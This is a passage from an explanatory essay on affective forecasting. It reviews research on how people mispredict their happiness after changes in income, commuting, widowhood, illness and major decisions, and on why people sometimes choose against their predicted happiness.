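| Women over 40 living alone and married | 13.2 | −1.7 |

The women were right that poorer people spend more time in a bad mood, but they expected the difference to be more than two and a half times as large as it was. Most of the error was about people on low incomes, who they predicted would spend 57.7% of their time in a bad mood. The actual figure was 32.0%. For people on high incomes, they predicted 25.7% and the actual figure was 19.8%.

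When people imagine being rich, they may picture golf or a large television, which may partly explain why their predictions go wrong. But American men with family incomes above $100,000 spent 37% of their waking time working and commuting and 20% on passive leisure such as watching television. For men with family incomes below $20,000, the figures were 29% and 35%. In a separate survey, women in Ohio felt less happy and more tense while working or commuting than during passive leisure. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that the focusing illusion leads some people to accept long commutes for better pay.

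They also argued that income has little to do with how people feel from moment to moment, but later research has revised that claim. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that emotional well-being rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, found no such plateau in 1.7 million phone reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why their results differed.

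Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalyzed the phone reports in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). Happiness levelled off at an income of about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. For most others it kept rising, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The 2010 study missed this because it used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people gave the happiest possible answers, so researchers could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

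The relationship between income and happiness is steady but weak. Typical happiness was about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with a gain of about 1.2 points. If the accountant's pay rises by half, the same pattern implies a gain of about 0.7 points. Her own gain could be larger or smaller, because the study compared people on different incomes and didn't follow anyone through a raise. According to Killingsworth and colleagues, the 2010 study found that a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as the difference between a weekend and a weekday, and less than a third as much as a headache.

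Very large differences in wealth may matter more. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) covers a later study in which Killingsworth found that millionaires and billionaires were happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* reports that the wealthiest groups averaged close to 6 on a 7-point scale of life satisfaction, while people with low incomes averaged just above 4. The comparison combines separate surveys and can't show that the money caused the difference. The surveys of the wealthy also didn't ask about moment-to-moment feelings.

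That omission matters because income is more closely related to life satisfaction than to momentary feelings. Among 745 women in Ohio, Kahneman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between household income and life satisfaction, but only 0.06 between income and average happiness over the previous day. They suspect that asking people about life as a whole makes them think about their status, so their answer is partly a focusing illusion. In an older experiment they describe, the correlation between students' reported general happiness and the number of dates they had been on in the past month was close to zero when the happiness question came first, but 0.66 when the dating question did.

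The newer income studies overturn the claim that money stops mattering at a modest income. They measured happiness at different incomes but not people's predictions, so they don't directly test whether people exaggerate the effect of money. But the phone reports show only a small effect on daily feelings, which would be easy to exaggerate.

### Expecting tastes to stay the same

Projection bias is the tendency to predict future tastes as if they will resemble present ones more than they will. Someone who shops for the week while hungry may buy too much food, because next week's appetite seems as if it will match today's. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned this idea into a formula:

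predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, future state) + α × u(c, present state)

Here c is what the person will have, such as a salary, and u is how good it feels to someone in a given state. The state can be hunger or, in the accountant's case, what she is used to. The number α measures the bias and runs from 0 to 1. At 0 she correctly foresees how her tastes will change, and at 1 she assumes they won't change at all.

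Suppose we rate how she feels on an average day, with her old job as zero. The higher salary would add 2 points at first, but she would get used to it and the gain would shrink to 0.5. This fading of an emotional response to a lasting change in circumstances is called hedonic adaptation. Suppose also that the traffic lowers her rating by 1 point and she never gets used to it. The table shows what she would predict if α were 0.5.

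| | At first | Once she is used to the job | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher salary | +2 | +0.5 | +1.25 |
| Traffic | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

She predicts that the new job will leave her a quarter of a point better off, so she takes it and ends up half a point worse off. Her forecast about the traffic is right because her feelings about it don't change, and the whole error comes from the salary. Her forecast for the job is −0.5 + 1.5α, so with these numbers she chooses wrongly whenever α is above one-third.

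If she also got used to the traffic, taking the job could be the right choice even though her prediction was too optimistic. Suppose the traffic ended up taking away 0.25 points instead of 1. She would predict a gain of 0.625 points from the job and actually gain 0.25.

The same bias could later keep her from leaving. After a year she is used to the higher salary, and going back to the old one would feel like a cut. Suppose it would feel like −1.5 at first and 0 once she had readjusted. With α at 0.5, she predicts that her old job would feel like −0.75, which is worse than the −0.5 she has now. She stays, although she would be half a point better off in her old job once she adjusted. This is an example of the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one has it, which Loewenstein and colleagues argue that projection bias magnifies.

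These numbers are made up, but the assumptions behind them have some support. Kahneman and colleagues cite evidence that a raise has a mostly temporary effect on life satisfaction. The German commuting studies found that people were less satisfied when their commutes were longer, which suggests that they don't fully adapt, though some may adapt more than others.

### Why experience doesn't correct the errors

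Football fans have experienced the aftermath of many games, yet they still overestimate how much the next result will affect their feelings. To learn from a bad forecast, people have to remember what they predicted and how they felt, and know how they would have felt if the outcome had been different.

Memory is an unreliable record of feelings. If the peak-end rule applies to her commute, the accountant may remember the day she was stuck for two hours behind an accident and the evening the road was clear, but forget the hundreds of dull journeys.

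People can repeat a forecasting error because they misremember how an experience felt. In the spring-break study by Wirtz and colleagues, students remembered enjoying their trip more than they had reported at the time, and this remembered enjoyment predicted whether they wanted to repeat it. So a student who had been mildly disappointed during the trip could come home wanting to go again.

Suppose a student predicts that a holiday will be an 8, experiences it as a 6 and remembers it as a 7, then uses that memory to forecast the next one. If each holiday feels like a 6 and memory always falls halfway between the forecast and the feeling, the error shrinks from two points to one after the first holiday, and to a quarter of a point after the third. So people might slowly learn to predict how holidays will feel, but most don't change careers or marry often enough to learn about those in the same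 way.

People may also misremember how they felt before a change. Coleman describes a study of kidney transplant patients who remembered their quality of life before the operation as much lower than they had rated it at the time. This made the operation seem more helpful than their own ratings showed.

Even a person with a perfect memory would remember only the option they chose. In the photography experiment, Gilbert and Ebert asked students how glad they were to have their rule rather than the other one. Students who could swap their prints were as content with their rule as students who couldn't. Those who could swap could not tell that they would probably have liked their print more if the choice had been final.

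### Errors that can change a choice

A bias leads to a wrong choice only if it changes how the options compare, because equal errors in both predictions cancel out.

The focusing illusion is especially likely to do this, because people comparing two options focus on how the options differ. Students credited California for its weather and overlooked what students in both regions had in common. Coleman calls this the isolation effect and gives the example of the students in the dormitory study, who based their forecasts mainly on the buildings. The accountant can easily compare the two salaries, but she hardly considers the friends and health she would have in either job.

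Projection bias causes unequal errors when people adapt more to one option's attractions than to its drawbacks. It does less harm when they adapt equally to both options.

Immune neglect makes people too afraid of options that might turn out badly. Suppose someone can stay in a safe job worth 0.5 points or start a business with an even chance of success. Success would be worth 3 points and failure −1, so the business is worth 1 point on average and is the better choice. If the person expects failure to feel like −4, the predicted value of the business falls to −0.5, and they stay in the job. Immune neglect also gives people too little reason to commit, because they don't foresee making peace with a final decision.

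Focalism is less likely to reverse a simple preference. A fan who exaggerates both the joy of a win and the misery of a loss still knows which to hope for, but may pay too much for a ticket or give the result too much weight when planning the week. Focalism could do more harm when someone compares a change with staying put, because the change is a vivid event and their present life isn't. They then overestimate how good an attractive move would be or how bad a frightening one would be.

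People remember experiences with a few intense pleasures or a good ending more fondly than steadily pleasant ones, so they can end up repeating the wrong experience.

These biases can also have opposite effects. The focusing illusion and projection bias both make the accountant's new job look better than it is, but if she is worried about failing at it, immune neglect makes it look worse. She can't tell which of the two jobs she has overrated just from knowing that people make these errors.

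## Do people misjudge how major life changes will affect them?

Most of the forecasts described so far were about elections, grades and football games, which change daily life little. Evidence about larger changes comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed people every year since 1984. From 1991 to 2004, participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and predicted how satisfied they would be in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2019) compared the predictions people made in their first interview after a major event with their ratings five years later.

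Neither question mentioned the event. This largely avoids Levine and colleagues' objection about people misreading the question.

### Foreseeing half of the recovery

Newly widowed people predicted an average life satisfaction of 5.80 in five years' time, but the actual average five years after losing a spouse was 6.84. Some of that gap may be due to age rather than bereavement, because most widowed people are old. *Forecasting life satisfaction across adulthood* (Lang, Weiss and colleagues, 2013) found that older adults in the same survey generally underestimated how satisfied they would be in five years, while younger adults overestimated it.

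To allow for this, Odermatt and Stutzer compared people's answers with those they had given more than three years before the event, and adjusted for age. In the first year after losing a spouse, people's life satisfaction was 1.24 points below its old level. Their forecasts for five years ahead were 0.62 points below their old forecasts, so they expected to recover only partly. Five years later they had recovered fully, to 0.02 points above their old level, and their forecasts had been 0.634 points too pessimistic.

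Dividing this error by the size of the recovery gives the share of the recovery that people failed to foresee:

α = (−0.617 − 0.017) / (−1.241 − 0.017) = 0.504

This is the α from the formula for projection bias, but here it also covers changes in circumstances, such as an unexpected new partner. The table gives the results for each event in points of life satisfaction, with small differences due to rounding. A negative error means people were too pessimistic.

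| Event | Effect in first year | Effect forecast for five years later | Actual effect five years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Unemployment after a workplace closed | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
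| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

The pessimism of the unemployed doesn't seem to come from gloomy people being more likely to lose their jobs. Odermatt and Stutzer looked separately at 358 people whose workplaces had closed, because a closure puts cheerful and gloomy employees out of work alike. The error was more than twice as large in this group.

The evidence is weaker for marriage and disability, where the errors were only marginally significant. The error for marriage shrank to about a third of its size among people who gave both a forecast and a rating five years later. For disability, the forecast looked too pessimistic only after the first five years. Between one and five years after onset, people's satisfaction was 0.40 to 0.50 points below its old level, close to the 0.49 they had forecast.

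Odermatt and Stutzer found no clear error in the forecasts people made after separation or divorce. People who had just separated were much less satisfied than before, but they correctly expected to be back to normal in five years. This result also helps with the worry that people simply repeated their answer about present satisfaction with a small adjustment, since the survey always asked about the future right afterwards. If they had, their forecasts after separation would have been too low as well.

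### Getting used to it, or finding someone new

A widow might be too pessimistic because she doesn't foresee getting used to life alone, or because she doesn't foresee meeting someone else. Only the first is a mistake about how she will adapt. The survey didn't record how likely people thought they were to find a new partner or job, so Odermatt and Stutzer had to separate the two explanations indirectly.

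People who were still widowed five years later had underestimated their later satisfaction by 0.627 points, almost exactly as much as widowed people in general. They can't have been too pessimistic about their chances of remarrying in that time, because none of them remarried. If anything, some had hoped for a partner they never found, which would make their forecasts too high. People who remained disabled were too pessimistic by 0.323 points. In both groups, unforeseen adaptation seems to explain much of the error.

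If anything, people who stayed unemployed for five years had been too optimistic about their future satisfaction, though there were too few of them to be sure. Their satisfaction showed no sign of recovering, so they had no adaptation to overlook. The pessimism among unemployed people in general may therefore have had more to do with the jobs they later found than with overlooking adaptation. Among people who stayed married, the excess optimism was smaller than in the full sample and no longer significant.

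This method rules out only changes in marital status, health status or employment. A widow who never remarries may still make new friends or move closer to her children, and she may not have predicted those changes either.

People may also start using the scale differently. A widow might answer 7 in the fifth year for a life she would once have called a 5. Odermatt and Stutzer checked this by comparing how people rated their lives in a given year with how they rated that same year when looking back a year later. For widowhood and unemployment, the two ratings did not differ significantly. They also considered whether widowed people might be embarrassed to tell an interviewer they expected to be over the death in five years. But people filled in about a third of the questionnaires without an interviewer present, and those showed errors of similar size.

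All the forecasts in this study came from people whose lives had already changed. The study therefore measured how well widows foresee their own recovery, without testing how well married women foresee widowhood. Someone deciding whether to marry has to forecast before the wedding, and that forecast could be better or worse than one made a few months after it. People also don't choose widowhood, disability or most job losses, and Odermatt and Stutzer acknowledge that it remains open how far their findings apply to choices.

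### Imagining illness

Studies of illness come closer to testing forecasts made in advance, because they ask healthy people to imagine being ill. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues studied 49 people with kidney failure. Most people with this condition are attached to a machine that filters their blood for about three hours, three times a week. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld device that prompted them throughout the day to rate their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

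The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy group's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But when the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average mood of −0.38, where a negative score means the mood is unpleasant on balance. This is one of the rare cases in which people are wrong even about whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant.

The patients made a similar mistake about health. They estimated that their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. So they seemed not to realize how far they had adapted to dialysis.

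With only 49 pairs, the study can't rule out a real difference in mood of up to about 0.3 points, but that is less than a third of the roughly one-point difference the healthy people expected. Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who declined and answered a short questionnaire reported about the same mood as those who took part. A more serious problem, also present in the tenure study, is that the forecasts and the experiences came from different people, so some of the healthy people may have been right that they would take it badly.

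Patients might also use "very pleasant" for a feeling that a healthy person would call only slightly pleasant. Riis and colleagues doubt this, because in related research the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings was larger on scales with clearly defined points. *Misimagining the Unimaginable*, a review of research on illness and disability, concludes that patients misreport their well-being and that healthy people mispredict it.

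Mispredictions like these could affect treatment. *Decision-making strategies* describes a study of colostomy, an operation that creates an opening in the abdomen for waste to leave the body. On a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), patients with a colostomy rated their quality of life at 0.92, while patients without one estimated it at 0.80. Riis and colleagues give the example of someone with a bowel disorder who overestimates how miserable a colostomy would be and is therefore too reluctant to have one. The gap shrinks when researchers draw people's attention to ways they could adapt, so doing this may be a partial remedy.

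In 2008 the physicians Jodi Halpern and Robert Arnold pointed out that no research had directly examined how accurately patients foresee their own well-being when they make such decisions. Later research found that patients can be too optimistic. *Accuracy of Expected Symptoms and Subsequent Quality of Life Measures Among Adults* (Hart, Summer and colleagues, 2023) followed 207 people with severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that makes it hard to breathe. The patients predicted, on a 7-point scale, how strongly they would experience ten emotions over the next two years.

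After three months, the patients' positive emotions were 0.26 points weaker than they had predicted and their negative emotions were 0.19 points stronger. After two years, the errors were 0.53 and 0.29 points. The true errors may have been larger, because by then about a quarter of the patients had died or become too ill to take part. Most patients also underestimated how breathless they would be, and 82% had never discussed their life expectancy with a doctor.

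Hart and colleagues also found that patients who had been too optimistic about their breathlessness and negative emotions had a worse quality of life later. This doesn't show that optimism harmed them, because a patient whose illness suddenly gets worse will have both a forecast that looks too optimistic and a poor quality of life. The researchers could only partly adjust for this.

The dialysis and lung disease studies needn't conflict. Healthy people imagining dialysis had to predict how they would feel about a fairly stable condition, and they overlooked that they would adapt. The lung patients already knew what their illness was like but had to predict how it would progress. Someone choosing a treatment may have to predict both, and could be too pessimistic about living with a condition and too optimistic about its course.

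*Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* complicates this explanation. Patients at the onset of a disability expected their quality of life to improve more than it did, even though they were recovering from surgery. They may have adapted less than they expected, or they may have raised their standards as they recovered, so that a real improvement didn't show in their ratings.

### How far people adapt

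Someone who expects lasting harm from a change is wrong only if people adapt to it. The psychologist Richard Lucas used the German panel and a similar British survey to follow people before and after major events. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, Lucas found that most people return to their earlier level of satisfaction within a couple of years of marrying, but that "adaptation is not inevitable." He found no adaptation to disability in either survey. But the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee used a different statistical model on one of the same surveys and found considerable adaptation to disability.

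Odermatt and Stutzer's results fall between these two. Six or more years after becoming disabled, people were still 0.37 points less satisfied than before. Their definition of disability included fairly mild conditions, and an average can hide large differences. Poole (2022), a doctoral thesis using British data from 2009 to 2018, found that the severity of a disability had the most influence on how much people's well-being changed. Coleman argues that people underestimate the harm done by mental illness and chronic pain because these are hard to imagine and hard to get used to. The German commuting studies suggest that long journeys are also hard to get used to.

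A 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues helped popularize the idea that people adapt to almost anything. As Riis and colleagues summarize it, people with paraplegia were "not that much less happy than lottery winners." But the study included only 22 winners and 29 people paralyzed in accidents, and it did not follow anyone over time.

In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a much larger lottery study, with different results. They compared Swedish players who had won large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing. The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effects on their happiness and mental health were smaller. Because chance decides who wins, this is better evidence that money itself raises life satisfaction than a comparison of rich and poor people would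 be.

### Leaving a decision to a coin

*Using emotion to guide decisions* notes that few studies of affective forecasting follow people through real, life-changing decisions. Comparing people who quit their jobs with people who don't is misleading, because the two groups differ in many other ways. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) avoided this problem by inviting people who were struggling with a decision to let a coin toss help them make it.

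Over about a year, visitors to a website tossed more than 22,000 virtual coins. The most common major questions were whether to quit a job and whether to end a relationship. Heads meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Levitt surveyed participants again two and six months later.

Many people ignored the coin, but not everyone did. For important decisions, those who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than those who got tails. Since the two groups were otherwise alike on average, Levitt could estimate how much a change affected happiness among the people whose decision depended on the coin:

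effect of the change = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

After six months, an important change had raised happiness by an estimated 2.15 points on a 10-point scale. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4. After two months, the estimated gain was 0.55 points, which could easily be due to chance. Smaller decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair or go on a diet, had no clear effect on happiness at either time.

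A person who can't decide whether to make a major change presumably expects both options to be about equally good. If such people forecast correctly on average, those who make the change should end up no happier than those who don't. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes.

The study's participants were unusual. Most had heard about it through *Freakonomics*, the popular economics franchise that Levitt co-founded, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to toss a coin to help them decide about their marriage or career. The estimate applies only to those undecided enough for the coin to sway them, so it is weak evidence about people who are content where they are.

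Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months, partly because the study ended before some people were due to get one. To check for bias, Levitt also surveyed friends or relatives whom about 30% of participants had named in advance. People who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply, so the coin probably changed fewer decisions than the surveys suggest. The surveys would also exaggerate the benefit of change if happy people were especially likely to reply after getting heads. Levitt found no sign of this, but the check was imprecise. Even a small bias could affect the result, because a gain of 2.15 points among 11% of people is a difference of only about a quarter of a point between everyone who got heads and everyone who got tails.

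Ratings from friends and relatives suggest that participants weren't exaggerating their happiness to justify a drastic step. By participants' own ratings, those who had made an important change were 1.34 points happier at six months than those who hadn't. By their friends' and relatives' ratings, the difference was 1.41 points. However, there were too few ratings from friends and relatives to check the estimate based on the coin.

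The gain may also have come from settling the question rather than from the change itself. People who stay in a job may keep wondering whether to quit, and quitting can end that. The photography experiment, in which students grew fonder of a print they couldn't swap, suggests that settling the question could matter. If it does, a firm decision to stay might have helped some people too.

### Before and after the decision

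Levitt didn't ask people how happy they expected to be with either option, so the study can't show that bad forecasts made them cautious. They may have put off a change to avoid the immediate upheaval, or stayed with a partner out of loyalty.

People may exaggerate the lasting harm of a separation while they are deciding, then see more clearly once it has happened, too late to help them decide. Students who had just been through a breakup reported being much happier than students who had never had one expected to be afterwards. Among Levitt's undecided participants, those who ended a relationship because of the coin seem to have been happier six months later. Germans who had already separated, however, predicted their recovery accurately. This explanation is only a guess, since the three groups differed in age and circumstances and nobody followed the same people from before the decision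 to years afterwards.

Job loss is an exception to this pattern, because newly unemployed people were still too pessimistic. Someone who fears losing a job may therefore put up with too much to keep it, although the long-term unemployed show that the fear isn't always exaggerated.

People tend to get used to material goods more easily than to social circumstances, according to a Medical Xpress (2019) report on Odermatt and Stutzer's study. That should worry the accountant, whose new job offers more money but less time with her family. Levitt's results might favor accepting the job, but they average over many different changes and may not apply to hers. The lottery study suggests that extra money could make her more satisfied with her life for years, but it gives less reason to expect that she will feel much happier from day to day.

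## Is choosing against one's own predicted happiness a mistake?

Suppose the accountant correctly predicts that the better-paid job with the long drive will leave her slightly less happy, but she takes it anyway because the money will pay for her children's education. She has made no forecasting error, and her choice may not be a mistake either.

People can end up less happy than they might have been because they were wrong about an outcome, as when someone expects a job to make them happier and it doesn't. They can also end up less happy because they gave up some happiness for something else they care about. A forecasting study can detect only errors about outcomes, so it can't show that happiness was the person's goal.

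The accountant could still be wrong about other outcomes. Her children might win scholarships, or might not want to go to university. She would then have misjudged what the money could do for them, and a study that recorded only her happiness would not detect that error.

### Comparing choices with predictions

To find out whether people pursue something besides happiness, researchers can compare their choices with the happiness they predict instead of the happiness they later feel. As before, e is the experienced feeling and b is the error in the forecast. If w is the weight a person gives to everything else about an option, they choose A over B whenever

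e(A) + b(A) + w(A) > e(B) + b(B) + w(B)

A study that compares choices with experienced happiness can't separate forecasting error (b) from other reasons for choosing (w). Someone who chooses the option that makes them less happy may have mispredicted it, or may have wanted it for another reason. Comparing choices with predicted happiness (e + b) avoids this problem because any forecasting error affects the choice and the prediction equally. If people cared only about happiness, w would be zero and they would always choose the option they expected to make them happier, however wrong their predictions were.

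Suppose the accountant predicts a happiness of 7 in her old job and 6.5 in the new one, and takes the new one. Something else about the new job must be worth more than half a point of happiness to her, even if both predictions turn out to be badly wrong.

### Less sleep for more money

Benjamin and colleagues made this comparison with 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. The study used 13 hypothetical choices, including the one mentioned earlier between an $80,000 job with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a $140,000 job with about six. Most participants said both which job would make them happier and which they would choose. The table shows their answers as percentages.

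| Answers | Denver patients | National sample | Cornell students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier with more sleep, and chose it | 58 | 74 | 29 |
| Happier with more money, and chose it | 29 | 18 | 46 |
| Happier with more sleep, but chose the money | 12 | 7 | 23 |
| Happier with more money, but chose the sleep | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people chose the job they thought would make them happier. Almost everyone who didn't gave up sleep for money.

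Across all the scenarios, people's choices matched their predicted well-being 83% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from below 50% to above 95%. When students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5% chose the fruit they expected to make them less happy. The researchers had included this question because it offered little to care about except enjoyment.

Agreement was lowest for the kinds of decisions that students had described as important. When the choice was between an interesting summer internship and a boring one that would help their career, 35% expected to be happier in the interesting one but chose the other. Only 3% did the reverse. Similarly, 22% chose a highly selective college although they expected to be happier at a more sociable one, and again 3% did the reverse. (The student percentages leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.)

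The Cornell students also predicted how each option would affect 11 other aspects of life. Of these, sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status added the most to predicted happiness in explaining the students' choices. Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor. It alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this only to 41%. For the internship, though, adding them raised the figure from 24% to 37%.

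Some of the disagreement could come from careless answers. To check, Benjamin and colleagues gave 230 of the students the survey twice and used the differences to estimate how noisy the answers were. After they corrected for this noise, the same four aspects still helped explain choices.

Asking about only one version of a scenario also misses people who would give up happiness for a larger reward. In one scenario, some of the Denver patients chose between a well-paid career and one that would leave a legacy after their death, at three different incomes. On average, 12% chose against their predicted well-being at any one income, but 22% did so for at least one of the three.

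A choice and a prediction can agree and both be wrong, so the 83% figure doesn't measure how often people choose well. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often predict and choose while comparing options side by side, but then live with only one of them. They may hardly notice a salary difference afterwards, even if it looked large in the comparison. Comparing choices with predictions shows what people are aiming for, but the forecasting studies are needed to show whether they get it.

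### Where new doctors want to train

People may not do in real life what they say they would do in a survey. Benjamin (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, therefore studied one of the most important decisions in a medical career, the choice of residency. American medical students finish their training with a hospital residency of three to seven years. They rank the programs that interviewed them, the programs rank the students, and an algorithm matches the two. The algorithm gives students almost no reason to misstate their preferences.

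The study surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools after they had submitted their rankings but before they knew the result. For each of their top four programs, they predicted their happiness and life satisfaction and rated nine features, all on a scale from 1 to 100.

Suppose two programs are equal except that one scores 20 points higher on a single feature. One can use the study's estimates to calculate the chance that a student would rank that program higher. A 50% chance means the feature makes no difference.

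| Feature on which one program is 20 points better | Chosen | Predicted happiness | Predicted life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% | 53% |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 63% | 52% | 53% |
| Career prospects | 65% | 54% | 59% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% | 63% |

Prestige clearly affected where students wanted to go but had no effect on how happy they expected to be. A partner's wishes also mattered much more to their choice than to their predicted happiness. Social life mattered less to their choice than to their predicted happiness.

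The students might have been giving up happiness during the residency for more of it later. The study tested this using their predictions of how happy they would be in the first ten years of their career, in the rest of it and in retirement. It combined these with their predictions for the residency, using the weights that best matched the students' choices. Even then, prestige and a partner's wishes mattered far more to the choice than to predicted lifetime happiness.

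When asked whether their ranking of the programs reflected their true preferences, 17% of the students said no, but less than 1% of all the students said this was because of a mistake. Some had ranked strategically, and many of the others mentioned their family or the location. The results were similar without the 17%.

Only about 18% of the students contacted completed the survey, so they may not be typical. They also rated the programs after ranking them, and may have talked themselves into expecting more happiness at their favorites. If so, the real gap between choice and predicted happiness could be larger than the one measured.

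People can also make forecasting errors and pursue goals other than happiness in the same decision. The medical students gave social life less weight in their choices than in their predictions of their own happiness. In the earlier study of university dormitories, students gave it too little weight even in their predictions. A medical student who did both would have two reasons for choosing less social life than would make them happiest, but only the prediction error is clearly a mistake.

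### A happy life or a healthy one

In the studies so far, people predicted how happy each option would make them. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, argue that this method may exaggerate how much people care about happiness. Someone might choose a healthier life for the sake of health and also predict that it will make them happy. Their choice and prediction would agree even if happiness had nothing to do with the choice. An anonymous reviewer of the study suggested that, similarly, people may predict that they will smile more in the life they prefer without choosing that life in order to smile.

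Adler and colleagues avoided this problem by including happiness in the description of each life. They asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to compare pairs of lives. One pair offered a choice between a life in which "you feel satisfied with your life" but don't have enough money to get by, and a life in which you have enough money but don't feel satisfied. Other versions described feeling happy, or feeling that the things one does are worthwhile.

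Overall, about 60% of answers favored the life with more well-being, but the share depended heavily on the alternative. The table shows the results for Britain. Each range covers the three descriptions of well-being.

| Alternative | Chose the life with more well-being |
|---|---|
| Career success | 71–82% |
| Education | 62–72% |
| Family | 59–69% |
| Income | 57–67% |
| Good health | 29–43% |

Everyone compared well-being with all five alternatives, and few people always chose it. In most versions of these short descriptions, well under 20% did.

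The percentages depend on how bad each life sounds, so they don't show that health matters more than happiness in general. "In poor health" could mean a sore back or constant pain. More people chose happiness when Adler and colleagues described the lives in more detail, with a happy man whose illness made it hard to walk far and a grumpy man in excellent health. With those descriptions, the American sample split almost evenly between health and well-being.

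People might also doubt that anyone could be ill and happy, and so choose health because they expect it to bring happiness. Forecasting errors could then affect their choice. Adler and colleagues asked a separate group how likely such lives were, and usually fewer than 20% called any of them unlikely.

Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) tested the same worry more directly in *Better the devil you know*. They gave about 4,000 people a similar choice between health and well-being, after telling a random half that many people with a chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This information made people slightly more likely to choose the happy life. Failing to foresee adaptation, as healthy people did when they imagined dialysis, therefore seems to explain only part of the preference for health. However, the study could underestimate its role, because the information was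 only two short paragraphs and may not have changed many people's minds about illness.

### Lay rationalism

People who knowingly choose against their predicted happiness could still be making a mistake. In 2003 the behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee and colleagues proposed that people are prone to "lay rationalism." As Benjamin and colleagues describe the theory, people making choices give too little weight to how they expect to feel and too much to things that seem more rational to consider, such as payoffs and features they can count. If the accountant is doing this, her w doesn't reflect a goal such as her children's education. She would be taking the job because a salary is easier to quantify than dreary evenings are, which isn't a good reason.

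The theory fits the results about money. Seven of the scenarios in the 2012 study offered more money in exchange for something else, such as sleep, free time, a shorter commute or being near friends. In all seven, more people favored the money when choosing than when predicting which option would give them greater well-being. Social pressure probably doesn't explain this, since it would usually push people away from the option that looks greedy.

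Lay rationalism is a less convincing explanation for the other results, because choices were also influenced by a sense of purpose, a family's happiness and a partner's wishes, which are no easier to count than one's own happiness. Some of the Cornell students also answered a question about whether they would rather live in a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained in recent decades. Among those who chose against their own predicted happiness, more chose the world with the freedoms than the world without them, and a preference for what can be counted doesn't easily explain that.

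Benjamin and colleagues also asked students about any choices they had made against their predicted happiness. Only 7% said these were a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret them. This is some evidence that the choices reflected considered preferences, but people who have made a poor choice may defend it. Something similar might explain why richer people in the 2017 study were more likely than others to prefer money to happiness. LSE's *Would you choose to be happy* speculates that money hadn't made them as happy as they had hoped, and that they found it easier to pretend happiness didn't matter than to question the goal of getting rich.

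If people overlook their feelings when they choose, asking about those feelings at the same time should bring their choices closer to their predictions. The 2012 study allows a rough test, because some people answered only the choice question or only the well-being question. The share favoring an option differed between the two questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points when separate groups answered them, and by 10.8 points when the same people answered both. So there is no sign that a reminder about happiness made people choose it more often. But some people who answered both may have assumed that the questions called for different answers.

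A better test would change how a feature is described without changing the feature itself. Researchers could describe the accountant's commute to some people as 60 minutes and to others as getting home after the children have eaten, while making sure both groups understood both facts. A considered preference should stay the same under both descriptions. If people gave the commute more weight only when it was given in minutes, that would support lay rationalism.

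Researchers could also point out the conflict to people who chose against their predicted happiness, give them a few weeks to think, and ask again. For real decisions, they could return years later and ask whether people got the other thing they wanted and would make the same choice again. An accountant who is less happy but glad to have paid for her children's education is a poor example of lay rationalism compared with one who can't say what the extra money was for.

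### The experience machine

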